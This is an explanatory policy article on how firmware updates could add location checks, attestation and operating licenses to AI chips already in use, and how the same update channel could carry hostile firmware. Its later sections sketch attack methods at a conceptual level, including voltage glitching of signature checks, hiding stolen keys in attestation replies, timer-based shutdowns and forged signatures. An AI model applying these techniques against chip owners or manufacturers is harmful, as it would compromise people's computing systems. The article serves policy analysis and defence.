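# Firmware updates in AI chips built for governance: adding verification later, and the risk of hidden control

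## What is firmware, and who decides which firmware an AI chip runs?

Firmware is software that controls a hardware device at the lowest level. It starts the device, sets it up and manages it while it runs. It is usually stored in memory that keeps its contents without power, and the US standards agency NIST notes that on many devices nobody ever replaces it. Makers of AI chips, however, keep issuing new firmware after the sale to fix faults and add features. These chips, also called accelerators, are processors specialized for AI work and used in data centers. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the leading designer is the American company NVIDIA.

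Firmware became an AI policy issue because governments want something physical to regulate. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verifiable controls are easier to place on computing hardware than on the data and algorithms that also go into AI. Some proposed laws and treaties would therefore have AI chips report on their own use, or limit it. If those functions are in replaceable firmware, whoever chooses the firmware also decides what the chip reports and which uses it limits.

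### Firmware, drivers and fixed circuits

An AI accelerator consists mostly of arithmetic circuits, but it also contains several small processors that manage the rest of the chip, and these run firmware. On recent NVIDIA chips, one of them is the GPU System Processor. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, it handles start-up and management tasks that the driver used to perform.

A driver is the program that a server's main processor uses to send work to the GPU. It runs outside the GPU, and the server's administrator can modify or replace it like other software. Firmware runs inside the GPU, which checks it before running it. But drivers and firmware can be packaged together. According to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, some GPU firmware comes from flash memory on the board, and the driver loads the rest from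 files on the server. Installing a new driver can therefore change the firmware too.

A full server rack holds many more pieces of firmware. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* lists separate packages for management controllers, network cards, switches and power supplies. The firmware may also come from more than one company, because several manufacturers make components that go onto each accelerator (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

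Firmware runs on circuits that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. These include a small read-only memory, which holds the first instructions the chip executes, and fuses that the factory burns once to store values such as a secret key unique to that chip. Designers put the first security checks in this layer because it is permanent, but any mistake in it also lasts as long as the chip does.

### Hashes and signatures

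A chip needs some way to tell its maker's firmware from anyone else's. The usual method combines two pieces of cryptography.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The SHA-384 function, which NVIDIA's chips use, turns a file of any size into a 384-bit number. Changing a single character produces an unrelated number. There is no known practical way to construct two different files with the same hash, so comparing hashes is as good as comparing whole files.

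A digital signature ties a hash to the holder of a secret. The signer has two matching keys: a private one, the signing key, and a public one that anybody may see. In the RSA scheme the public key consists of a large number N, the product of two primes, and an exponent e. The private key is another exponent, d, which is easy to calculate only for someone who knows the two primes. To sign a hash h, the signer computes

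s = h^d mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. To check the signature s, anyone can compute s^e mod N and see whether the result is h.

Small numbers show how this works. Take N = 61 × 53 = 3233, e = 17 and d = 2753. If a firmware file has the hash 2790, its signature is 65. The chip raises 65 to the 17th power, divides by 3233 and gets the remainder 2790, which matches. Suppose somebody now alters the file and its hash becomes 2791. The old signature still yields 2790, so the check fails, and producing a new signature requires d. Anyone can split 3233 into its primes, but NVIDIA's version uses an N of roughly 3,000 bits. (Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it.)

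A valid signature establishes that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. It carries no information about what the file does.

### An ordinary update

An update begins when the chip maker's engineers compile the new firmware into a single file, called an image. They then hash the image and sign the hash. The packages NVIDIA publishes for its GB200 compute trays have "prod-signed" in their file names.

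The owner's staff install the firmware. Under NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for its own DGX servers, the administrator stops all GPU work, compares the installed versions with the new ones, and loads the firmware package through the server's management controller. One command updates all the components on the GPU tray in parallel. The administrator then cuts and restores the power and checks the version numbers again to confirm the change.

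When the power returns, the chip performs secure boot: it checks at start-up that firmware carries a valid signature, and runs it only if it does. Some component has to make the first check, and no component below it can check that one in turn. This is the root of trust. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations it is a dedicated security processor that starts from read-only memory, and the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* sets out the sequence:

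1. The security processor completes its own secure boot while the driver waits.
2. The driver sends it a message with the location of the next piece of firmware, along with that firmware's hash, a signature and a public key.
3. The security processor verifies the signature and, if it is valid, starts that firmware.
4. That firmware checks and launches the larger program that manages the GPU.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this process on NVIDIA's H100 and reports that some boards have a separate controller, made by Microchip, that also checks the security processor's firmware. On those boards, the firmware must pass both an external and an internal check.

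The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so an attacker could sign a malicious image with their own key, send the matching public key with it, and the signature would verify. The check protects the chip only if the chip can already recognize the right public key. Designers commonly store that key, or a hash of it, in read-only memory or fuses, although the kernel documentation does not describe NVIDIA's method. Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers*, published by NIST, counts the keys that check updates as part of the "Root of Trust for Update". Whoever sets up the root of trust, usually before the chip is first sold, therefore decides whose signatures it accepts.

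Secure boot alone doesn't block old firmware, which still carries a valid signature, so the chip also needs a version counter. Secure boot can also be attacked physically. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common physical attack, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the instant of the signature check. If the chip isn't protected against this, the check can wrongly pass. The attack requires access to the hardware and precise timing, so it suits someone who possesses a chip better than someone who wants to change thousands of chips remotely.

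### How a chip proves what it is running

Secure boot protects the chip from unsigned firmware, but people elsewhere cannot see that it happened. With remote attestation, the chip sends them a signed report of the firmware it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet engineering community's reference description of remote attestation, separates the roles involved. An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier evaluates that evidence, often against reference values that describe acceptable firmware, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device.

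NVIDIA burns a secret key into the fuses of each H100. Gu and colleagues found that at start-up the chip combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign the report. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component. A chain of five certificates links the signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate, and the verifier checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked. It then downloads the reference values, also from NVIDIA, and compares them one by one with those in the report. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

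NVIDIA can also check the evidence itself. Through Fleet Intelligence, its GPU monitoring service for data-center operators, it receives the evidence, compares it with its own reference values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. This works well for an operator worried about tampering by a third party. It offers much less protection against NVIDIA itself, or a government able to compel NVIDIA, because a harmful image that the company had signed and added to its reference values would pass. According to the forum answer, NVIDIA's attestation also does not directly check the driver running on the server.

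### Who controls what

Four parties have some power over the firmware on a chip, and each depends on at least one of the others.

| Party | What it controls | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The firmware's contents, the signing key and the reference values for attestation | Usually, the hands to install an update on a customer's machine |
| Owner | Whether and when to install an update | A signing key that the chip recognizes |
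| Cloud operator | The running machine, its power supply and which customer uses which GPU | A signing key that the chip recognizes |
| Government with jurisdiction over the maker | The law that the maker must obey | A signing key of its own, under today's usual arrangement |

The owner and the cloud operator are often the same company. Gu and colleagues assume a hostile operator when they analyze the H100's defenses. Such an operator can try to load different firmware, move GPUs between customers, detach them, or deny service. Secure boot limits the operator to firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It does not prevent denial of service, which the chip's security model leaves out of scope. A customer who rents a GPU has less control, but if the customer's virtual machine contains the driver, it also supplies the firmware that comes with the driver. That firmware must also carry NVIDIA's signature.

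Owners can veto an update by not installing it, but they then go without its security fixes. They can install only images that the maker has signed, so one company, through its signing key, decides what counts as valid main firmware for the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne conclude that anyone who wants to add governance functions through firmware would probably need substantial help from the chip's designer.

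A government can influence which firmware a chip runs through the company that makes it. It can try to require the company to sign a certain firmware image, or forbid it to sign another, without having the signing key itself. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early report from the Washington think tank CNAS, presented this as an advantage. It suggested delivering changes in export rules through a software update, and using firmware to tie an exported chip's operation to a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator would periodically renew. Congress is now negotiating a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act. Its definition of a security mechanism includes firmware, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

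### What a governance-enabled accelerator adds

A governance-enabled accelerator is an AI chip that can verify or restrict its own location or use on behalf of a regulator or treaty partner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) catalogs 20 hardware-level mechanisms, ranging from some that are deployable now to others that are still speculative. Location verification is one of the simplest proposals to understand.

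The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites one estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher Tavenner interviewed, favors locating chips by measuring how long a signal takes to make a round trip between a chip and a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 3,000 kilometers in total, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers. That rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer.

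The chip also has to sign its reply, or any computer near the server could answer on its behalf. The test therefore depends on keeping the chip's key secret, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might extract it. Even so, Feldgoise and colleagues compared the method with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar.

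NVIDIA has built a version of this that estimates a chip's location by communicating with NVIDIA's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. When NVIDIA announced its monitoring software in December 2025, it said that the service was optional, installed by the customer and unable to change how the GPU operates, and that its GPUs contain no kill switches or backdoors. A mandate would make the service compulsory. Putting it in firmware would also remove it from the customer's control, which would help against smugglers but make everyone else uncomfortable.

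The signature check itself causes the discomfort, because the root of trust accepts either a location test or an order to stop working if the signature is valid. Whoever can sign firmware can therefore change the chip's rules. That need not be a single company. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips whose rules could be set by anyone from the owner alone to a quorum of states. With the chips now in data centers, though, a rival government that buys an accelerator has to trust both the maker, which holds the signing key, and the government that can give the maker orders.

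## What could an update add to chips that are already in use?

Some researchers want governance functions in firmware mainly because the rules can be changed later, although this also makes foreign buyers nervous. A government could add a check that nobody had thought of when the buyer ordered the chips. Firmware can use only the counters, memory and keys that the factory built in, so the hardware limits what an update can add.

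### The case for leaving the rules open

Nobody knows which rules an AI treaty would contain. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) lists candidates including a limit on the total computation in a training run, a ban on certain training data, and compulsory safety tests partway through training. A circuit that only counts computation could not enforce the last two. A programmable processor could enforce any of them, and governments could later withdraw a rule that proved too blunt.

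New hardware also takes a long time to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add governance circuits to all the leading designs. Older chips would then stay useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, or longer if sales of new chips slow down. An update could reach the older chips while they are still useful.

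In January 2024, CNAS proposed that Washington start with firmware licenses for chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling, then move to chips that reveal tampering, and finally to chips that resist it. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. It also noted that a government could require the features now and decide later whether to use them.

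The third argument is that an update could change who controls the chips. In the talk *flexHEG*, David "davidad" Dalrymple says a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would have to let authorized parties change its policies, perhaps every ten minutes, so that they could respond to an AI emergency. It would also have to let them change the procedure for making changes. One state, or a small group, could then start the scheme and bring in others later without making a new batch of chips.

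Ordinary firmware updates could not work at that speed, because each one stops the GPU and cuts its power. The policies would instead have to be signed data that the running firmware loads. Davidad describes a separate processor that receives them by broadcast.

Davidad does not want everything to be changeable, though. The owner must be able to trust that the device will never secretly spy on or corrupt its work, whatever firmware arrives later. The authority may stop certain computations, but only under policies it has disclosed. Every function must also work on a machine that can receive data but physically cannot send any. Some updates should be irreversible, so that governments can promise never to restrict certain uses. These conditions require some parts of the design to be ones that no update can change.

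### An operating license delivered by firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how an update could add one such function to existing chips. The new firmware would stop a chip from computing unless it held an unused operating license from a regulator. CNAS and the research organization RAND had already proposed the idea in outline, and Petrie looked for the simplest version that a chip maker could release quickly.

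A license is a small file, signed by the regulator, that lists the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity of the chip that may use it, and a license number. Clock cycles are the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie chose them because all AI chips can count them and the count closely follows running time. The count doesn't show what the chip is computing, which is acceptable if the aim is only to switch the chip on or off.

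The control flow has five steps:

1. After secure boot, the chip looks for a license in memory that keeps its contents without power.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example), and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no license passes, the chip sends an error message and refuses to compute.
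4. If one passes, the chip records the license number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
5. The meter falls as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

Suppose a chip has already used license number 12, and its owner loads number 13 with Petrie's example allowance of 10^15 cycles. At an assumed speed of 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second, the license lasts

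10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds,

or about 6.8 days. If the owner then loads number 13 again, the chip rejects it, because the number is no longer higher than the last one used. Copying the file to another chip fails too, because the identity does not match. A chip that ran all year would need about 54 licenses.

The regulator can stop the chip by not issuing license number 14. It doesn't have to find the chip or send it anything, which is useful if a smuggler has it. But the chip can keep running for up to 6.8 days, and for longer if the owner has saved up licenses. Petrie suggests that regulators could require proof through remote attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. Even without stockpiling, withholding a license is much slower than Davidad's proposal, under which about 980 policy updates could arrive before a single license runs out.

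Restarts are also a problem, because in Petrie's basic version the owner loses whatever remains on the meter when the chip loses power. A data center that restarted a chip every day would need a new license every day, even if each license allowed a week of work.

The chip also needs a record of used licenses that the owner cannot erase. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, which can change only once, but guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of them. If each license uses one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years at 6.8 days per license. Making them last five years would require licenses of about 18 days and no restarts, and a regulator's refusal to issue a new license could then take up to 18 days to take effect.

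Petrie also offers a version without this record. Each time the chip starts, it sends the regulator a request containing a new random number, and it accepts only a signed reply to that request. An old reply is useless because the number has changed. The disadvantage is that the owner needs a new reply from the regulator after every restart.

In both versions, the chip recognizes the regulator by a public key stored in the firmware. The chip maker's signature protects that key from tampering by the owner, but the maker could replace the key by signing new firmware. Petrie argues that chip makers probably shouldn't decide who gets a license, because they have a conflict of interest. The firmware design still relies on them not to take that power.

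Petrie roughly estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Petrie compared the work to the limits that NVIDIA placed on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, which were probably harder to write because they had to distinguish mining from other work. NVIDIA's product documents suggested that the H100 already had the most important security features, but Petrie did not have the chip's internal design and could not tell how much secure memory was free.

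### What has happened since

Two years later, in April 2026, Ansari placed hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari reviewed only published work, so the rating would miss anything a company had built privately. Similar products exist in less hostile settings, such as Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features that a customer has paid for. RAND compared Intel On Demand with its own licensing proposal, in which an unlicensed GPU would fall to 1% of its normal performance.

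Petrie's next proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), moved the license check out of firmware. Petrie warns that a sophisticated physical attack could target a single point of failure in the earlier design. The new design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks its own licenses and controls an essential operation, such as addition or data routing, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

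This lock is stronger but less flexible, because the regulator's public key is part of the circuit and neither an attacker nor the chip maker can replace it with an update. Nobody can add the blocks to a finished chip either.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adopts licensing as a "pause button", with licenses issued by a national regulator or treaty body and quotas counted in arithmetic operations instead of clock cycles. A chip without a license could also be slowed instead of stopped, and Ma and Forzani (2026) study ways to do this in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. In simulations of an NVIDIA A100, they cut the performance of some AI calculations by up to 80% by restricting access to the chip's internal memory. Their preferred methods need new circuits, but lowering the clock speed also worked. GPUs normally have circuits for that already,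 so it looks like the more realistic option for an update to an existing chip.

Work on flexHEG has moved more slowly than its supporters hoped. *Memo* (2024) predicted that a concentrated research effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. According to Petrie and Aarne, a prototype could measure an accelerator's power use by April 2025. A year later, Ansari still rated the wider flexHEG design as needing research and development.

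### A plausible sequence of additions

A government building up a scheme on existing chips would probably begin with functions that only report, because they require less from the hardware and a mistake in them is less likely to stop a data center.

The **location check** is the addition closest to being used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) includes it among the methods that the United States could introduce in about a year at relatively low cost, because it uses attestation functions that chips already have. It provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar also suggests that experience with export controls could prepare such methods for use in international AI agreements, which would put the supporters' gradual path into practice.

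To verify its location, a chip needs its own secret key and a connection fast enough to give a useful answer. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, asks for accuracy of roughly 100 to 500 kilometers. Every millisecond of delay in the chip or the network adds 150 kilometers to the possible distance, so a 500-kilometer limit allows a little over three milliseconds of delay. According to The Standard, NVIDIA planned to offer its location service first on Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation than earlier generations, and was looking at options for the older chips.

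**Firmware attestation** lets a regulator check, from a chip's signed report, whether the chip has installed an update the regulator ordered. The chip must have a protected key from the factory and a reliable way to measure its firmware at start-up. An update can then add items to the report, such as the current value of the version counter or the number of the last license used.

A chip may have the hardware for attestation even if its vendor does not offer the service for it. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, now available to all its data-center customers, monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but provides attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper chips can still produce the evidence that attestation requires. Intel (2026) lists the H100, a Hopper chip, among the GPUs that its own attestation service supports, both singly and in groups.

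An **operating license** is the first of these additions that can stop a chip. It requires secure boot, a version counter, protected memory, a unique identity, a meter and a halt mechanism that the chip's owner cannot bypass. The regulator would also want attestation in place beforehand, because otherwise an owner could claim to have installed the licensing firmware while still running the old version.

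An update could add a **workload report**, which would describe what the chip had been computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an update could also limit chips to approved functions, for instance by preventing training across more than 16 GPUs. The H100 already collects some of the data a workload report would need, including counts of arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. Petrie and Aarne report that one of its management processors has access to everything in the GPU.

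However, NVIDIA's engineers built these counters for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering when someone is determined to cheat. Each counter also measures work on only one chip. If 25,000 chips each record 4 × 10^20 operations, the total is 10^25, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But the same counts could come from one training run or from 25,000 unrelated jobs.

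The report must follow the data between chips to tell these cases apart. In the flexHEG design by Petrie and colleagues, each guarantee processor attaches a running total of computation to the results it passes on, so the final model carries the total used to produce it. The links between chips must be encrypted and authenticated, or an owner could remove the totals in transit.

| Addition | What the chip must already have | Readiness in April 2026, according to Ansari |
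|---|---|---|
| Location check | A secret device key and a fast connection | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions need research |
| Firmware attestation | A secret device key and trustworthy measurement at start-up | Near-term with commercial technology; research needed to withstand a state |
| Operating license | Version counter, protected memory, unique identity, usage meter and a secure way to halt | Needs research and development |
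| Workload report | Reliable counters or access to memory, spare processing power and protected links | Needs research and development |

"Near-term" on this scale means that the mechanism requires engineering but no fundamental research. The more useful a function is to a treaty, the lower its rating. Supporters have the two lowest-rated functions in mind when they say that rules could change without new chips.

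### What no update can supply

An update can change how a chip uses its parts, but it cannot add parts. Some missing parts have workarounds, but without others the chip can never support certain functions securely.

Ordinary flash memory is easy to rewrite, so an owner could copy its contents before using a license and restore the copy afterwards. The chip would then treat the license as new. Signing the record of license use doesn't help, because the old record also has a valid signature. The chip needs either a counter that can't be turned back or fresh permission from the regulator at each start-up. Without such a counter, an owner could also remove the whole licensing function by reinstalling an earlier version of the firmware.

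**A trusted clock.** A cycle counter advances only while the chip is running, so Petrie's 6.8-day license lasts almost two weeks if the owner runs the chip for half of each day, and it doesn't run down at all while the chip is in storage. A rule that takes effect on a particular date requires a clock that the owner cannot set back. *Memo* asks for one with protection against tampering and a power source that keeps working when the chip is disconnected. Firmware could get the time from an outside server, but an owner who controls the network can delay or block the messages.

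**Unique device keys.** Petrie notes that firmware could create an identity for a chip that lacks one, if the chip has secure memory to store it. That would be enough to assign a license, but it would not give a distant regulator much confidence in the chip's reports. Without a secret installed at the factory, the regulator could not reliably tell the real chip from a computer imitating it.

**Processing power and fast encryption.** Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor that can recheck a sample of the accelerator's work. To keep up with one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, the processor would need about 1/192 of the chip's total computing power. Their design also encrypts network traffic at 800 gigabits per second or more, which requires dedicated circuits.

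**Physical protection.** A firmware update cannot add a sealed box around a chip or sensors that detect someone opening it. Such enclosures exist for small security processors, but an AI chip produces far more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a 700-watt chip cooled through two centimeters of solid copper would run 42 degrees Celsius hotter than the outside of the box. They think engineers can probably solve the heat problem, but are less sure whether the best enclosures would stop a state from tampering with the chip.

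How much the missing protection matters depends on who is trying to cheat. Ansari expects commercial firms to rely mostly on modified firmware and flaws in the license check, which good secure boot and careful design can address. Well-funded criminal groups could attack individual chips physically. States have laboratories that can alter circuits, although altering thousands of chips would be very expensive. A firmware license could therefore be useful against smugglers long before a rival government would accept it as proof of compliance.

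Petrie and Aarne suggest an option between new firmware and new chips, which is to add a guarantee processor in an expansion slot or replace the network card that connects an accelerator to the rest of the data center. The network card can read the data that passes through it and the accelerator's memory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes collecting evidence outside the accelerator, from the data entering and leaving a cluster, but this method cannot find chips that a state has not declared.

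These options would still require people to install equipment in each data center, and the owner's cooperation would matter more than the chip maker's signature. For physical security, Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with seals, locks and cameras like those inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. They estimate that a team could have a version ready for data centers in one to three years. Inspectors would then have a good chance of noticing if a government had opened many of its own machines, though these measures would not stop it from doing so.

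## What could a government do with the same update channel?

An update channel that could add a location check to a chip could also install firmware that copies the owner's data or disables the chip. The risk for a foreign owner is that a government will get hostile firmware signed and find a way to install it.

### What a hostile update needs

Surveillance firmware has to read the owner's data and then send it off-site. Reading it is easier, because one of the H100's management processors already has access to everything in the GPU. Sending it is harder, because a GPU normally reaches the outside world through a server and network that the owner controls and can watch for unexpected traffic. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size to an unknown address would be hard to miss.

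Small secrets are much easier to hide. Suppose each chip answers a location check once a day, and its reply includes a 32-byte random number. Hostile firmware could replace that number with encrypted data, and the owner could not tell, because well-encrypted data looks random. A fleet of 100,000 chips could send out 3.2 megabytes a day. At that rate, sending out the 140-gigabyte model would take about 120 years, but a key that unlocks an encrypted copy of the model may be only 32 bytes long and would fit in one reply.

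Firmware can disable a chip without any way to send data out. It needs only a condition and an action to take when the condition is met. Yuyuantiantan's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), an article linked to Chinese state television, describes a chip that shuts down after 500 hours of use, or about three weeks of continuous work. The article's example relies on a special circuit, but firmware could do the same with the cycle counter that Petrie would use to meter licenses.

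Firmware could also slow a chip down instead of stopping it. A 5% slowdown would stretch a 60-day training run to about 63 days, and the owner might blame a fault or a badly tuned program.

### How far isolation protects an owner

Owners of sensitive systems often restrict their network connections. An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other.

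| Connection to the outside | Sending data out | Stopping chips by remote command | Stopping chips with a built-in timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Data diode, inward only | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| Data diode, outward only | Possible | Blocked | Possible |
| Air gap | Blocked | Blocked | Possible |

"Blocked" refers only to the network. People still carry disks and spare parts in and out of isolated data centers, and firmware could hide data on a disk or respond to a command concealed in a file. A timer works in every case because it arrives inside the update, which even an isolated owner has to bring in somehow. Isolation doesn't stop the timer once it is on the chip.

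The owner can try an update on a few machines first. But a two-week test would miss a 500-hour timer, and even a much longer test could miss firmware that acts on a certain date. Installing the update in stages would help against a timer that counts operating hours, because the chips would fail at different times, but not against a fixed date.

Isolation also conflicts with some governance functions. A chip that cannot send data cannot respond to a location check, so Davidad's condition that every function must work on a receive-only machine would rule out online location checks. A commercial cloud provider cannot isolate its machines in either direction, because customers submit work and collect results over the network.

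### Choosing the victims

A government that wanted to spy on one laboratory would probably send hostile firmware only to selected chips, because fewer people would then have a chance to notice it.

Random inspections are a poor defense against hostile firmware sent to only a few chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose thoroughly testing about one in every 1,000 newly made devices. They calculate that this would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. If inspectors checked firmware at the same rate and only ten chips had received the hostile version, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%.

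The maker could also send everyone the same file and include in it a list of chips or places where it should behave differently. Every chip would then report the same hash, so comparing hashes would reveal nothing. But every customer would have a copy of the hostile code, and one of them might find it.

A government can sometimes target one country by disabling a chip model sold mainly there. Yuyuantiantan points out that nearly all of NVIDIA's H20 chips go to China, so a shutdown function in that model would cause almost no damage elsewhere.

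### Compelled signing: Apple and the FBI

A government without a signing key can try to force the maker to sign an update. The best-known attempt began after two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI recovered one attacker's work phone, an iPhone 5C, but could not unlock it. The phone imposed delays after wrong passcodes and might erase its data after ten wrong attempts.

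On February 16, 2016, Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, ordered Apple to help the FBI. The order described a software file, signed by Apple, that would bypass the erase function, remove the delays and let the FBI enter passcodes electronically. Apple was to code the phone's unique identifier into the file so that it would run only on that phone. The FBI needed Apple because an iPhone, like an AI chip, checks for its maker's signature before it runs new system software.

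Apple refused. In an open letter, *A Message to Our Customers*, it called the software a backdoor and warned that others could use the technique again on any number of phones. In court, Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the All Writs Act, the 1789 law behind the order, did not allow a court to impose this burden. Later that month, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn rejected a government request about another iPhone. In March the government withdrew the San Bernardino request because an outside party had helped it unlock the phone, so no higher court ruled on the order.

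The San Bernardino case shows that a government has asked for a file signed by the maker that would weaken a device's defenses and work only on that device. The case does not settle whether US courts would enforce such an order against a chip maker. The FBI also had the phone, with the consent of its owner, the county that had employed the attacker, whereas a government that wanted to disable a foreign data center would still have to get the file onto the chips. The public learned about the order immediately, and Apple could contest it openly. An order that came with a duty of secrecy would give foreign owners no such warning.

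### Secret cooperation and the Newag trains

A maker might also help willingly. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) warn that governments could coerce or bribe vendors to sign compromised updates for particular users. Instead of writing an obvious kill switch, a cooperative maker could leave a subtle flaw in the firmware, tell the government how to exploit it, and call it a bug if anyone noticed. Aarne and Petrie mention a long-standing suspicion of this kind, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating random numbers.

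A dispute over Polish trains gives some idea of what a hidden lock can look like. In 2022, several Impuls trains made by Newag would not start after SPS, an independent workshop, serviced them. SPS hired members of the security group Dragon Sector, who extracted the software from the trains' computers and analyzed it. They presented their findings at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg in December 2023.

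Dragon Sector found that the trains' software contained the coordinates of several workshops belonging to Newag's competitors. A train that spent ten days or more at one of them would not run. Some trains also locked after a mechanic replaced certain parts. One displayed a compressor fault because a certain date had passed, although the compressor worked. Newag denies installing the locks and has sued the researchers.

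The Newag trains show that a lock needs little code. A check of the location or date is enough, together with an error message that sends mechanics to the wrong part. Outsiders found the locks only after trains had stopped and somebody had paid for an investigation. Researchers might find an AI chip harder to examine, especially if the maker encrypts its firmware. The Newag case involves an alleged commercial motive and no government, so it isn't evidence of how likely a chip maker is to cooperate with a government.

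### A signature without the maker's help: Flame

Governments can also get a signature without the maker's knowledge. Flame was a spying program that researchers discovered in May 2012, mainly on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. An infected computer could pose as a Microsoft update server and send Flame to other machines on its network. Windows accepted Flame as an update because its signature appeared to come from Microsoft. *The Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together.

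The attackers obtained a valid Microsoft signature without having Microsoft's signing key. In its security advisory, Microsoft traced the problem to a licensing service for business customers, which issued certificates automatically and signed them using an old hash function, MD5. Researchers already knew how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. The attackers prepared an ordinary certificate that the service would sign and another, with the same hash, that would let them sign Windows software. A signature covers only the hash, so Microsoft's signature on the first certificate was also valid on the second. Marc Stevens, a cryptographer in Amsterdam, later showed that the attackers had used an unpublished version of this technique.

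The same trick should not work against the SHA-384 hashes on NVIDIA's chips. But the weakness in Microsoft's system was in a licensing service that few people would have thought of as part of Windows Update. A chip maker has to protect every certificate and service that its chips trust, including those that no longer get much attention.

Attackers can also steal a key. BleepingComputer reported in March 2022 that criminals were signing malware with two expired NVIDIA certificates, which the extortion group Lapsus$ had stolen and leaked. Those certificates were for Windows software and would not have worked for GPU firmware. But Syta and colleagues explain that an attacker with a working key and control of the victim's network connection could deliver false updates without the maker knowing. The maker would then have to stop its chips from accepting the key, which is difficult if the key is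 in their permanent circuits.

### China's complaint about the H20

NVIDIA developed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export restrictions in late 2023. Washington banned its sale in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned NVIDIA to explain the "backdoor" risks in the chip.

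The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator required NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. NVIDIA replied that evening that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody remote access or control.

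The statement did not identify a vulnerability, a firmware version or a test result. The summons was not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs contrasted it with the formal cybersecurity review that the American memory maker Micron failed in May 2023, after which some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using Micron's products. The CAC had not opened a review of NVIDIA, but the summons suggested that it might.

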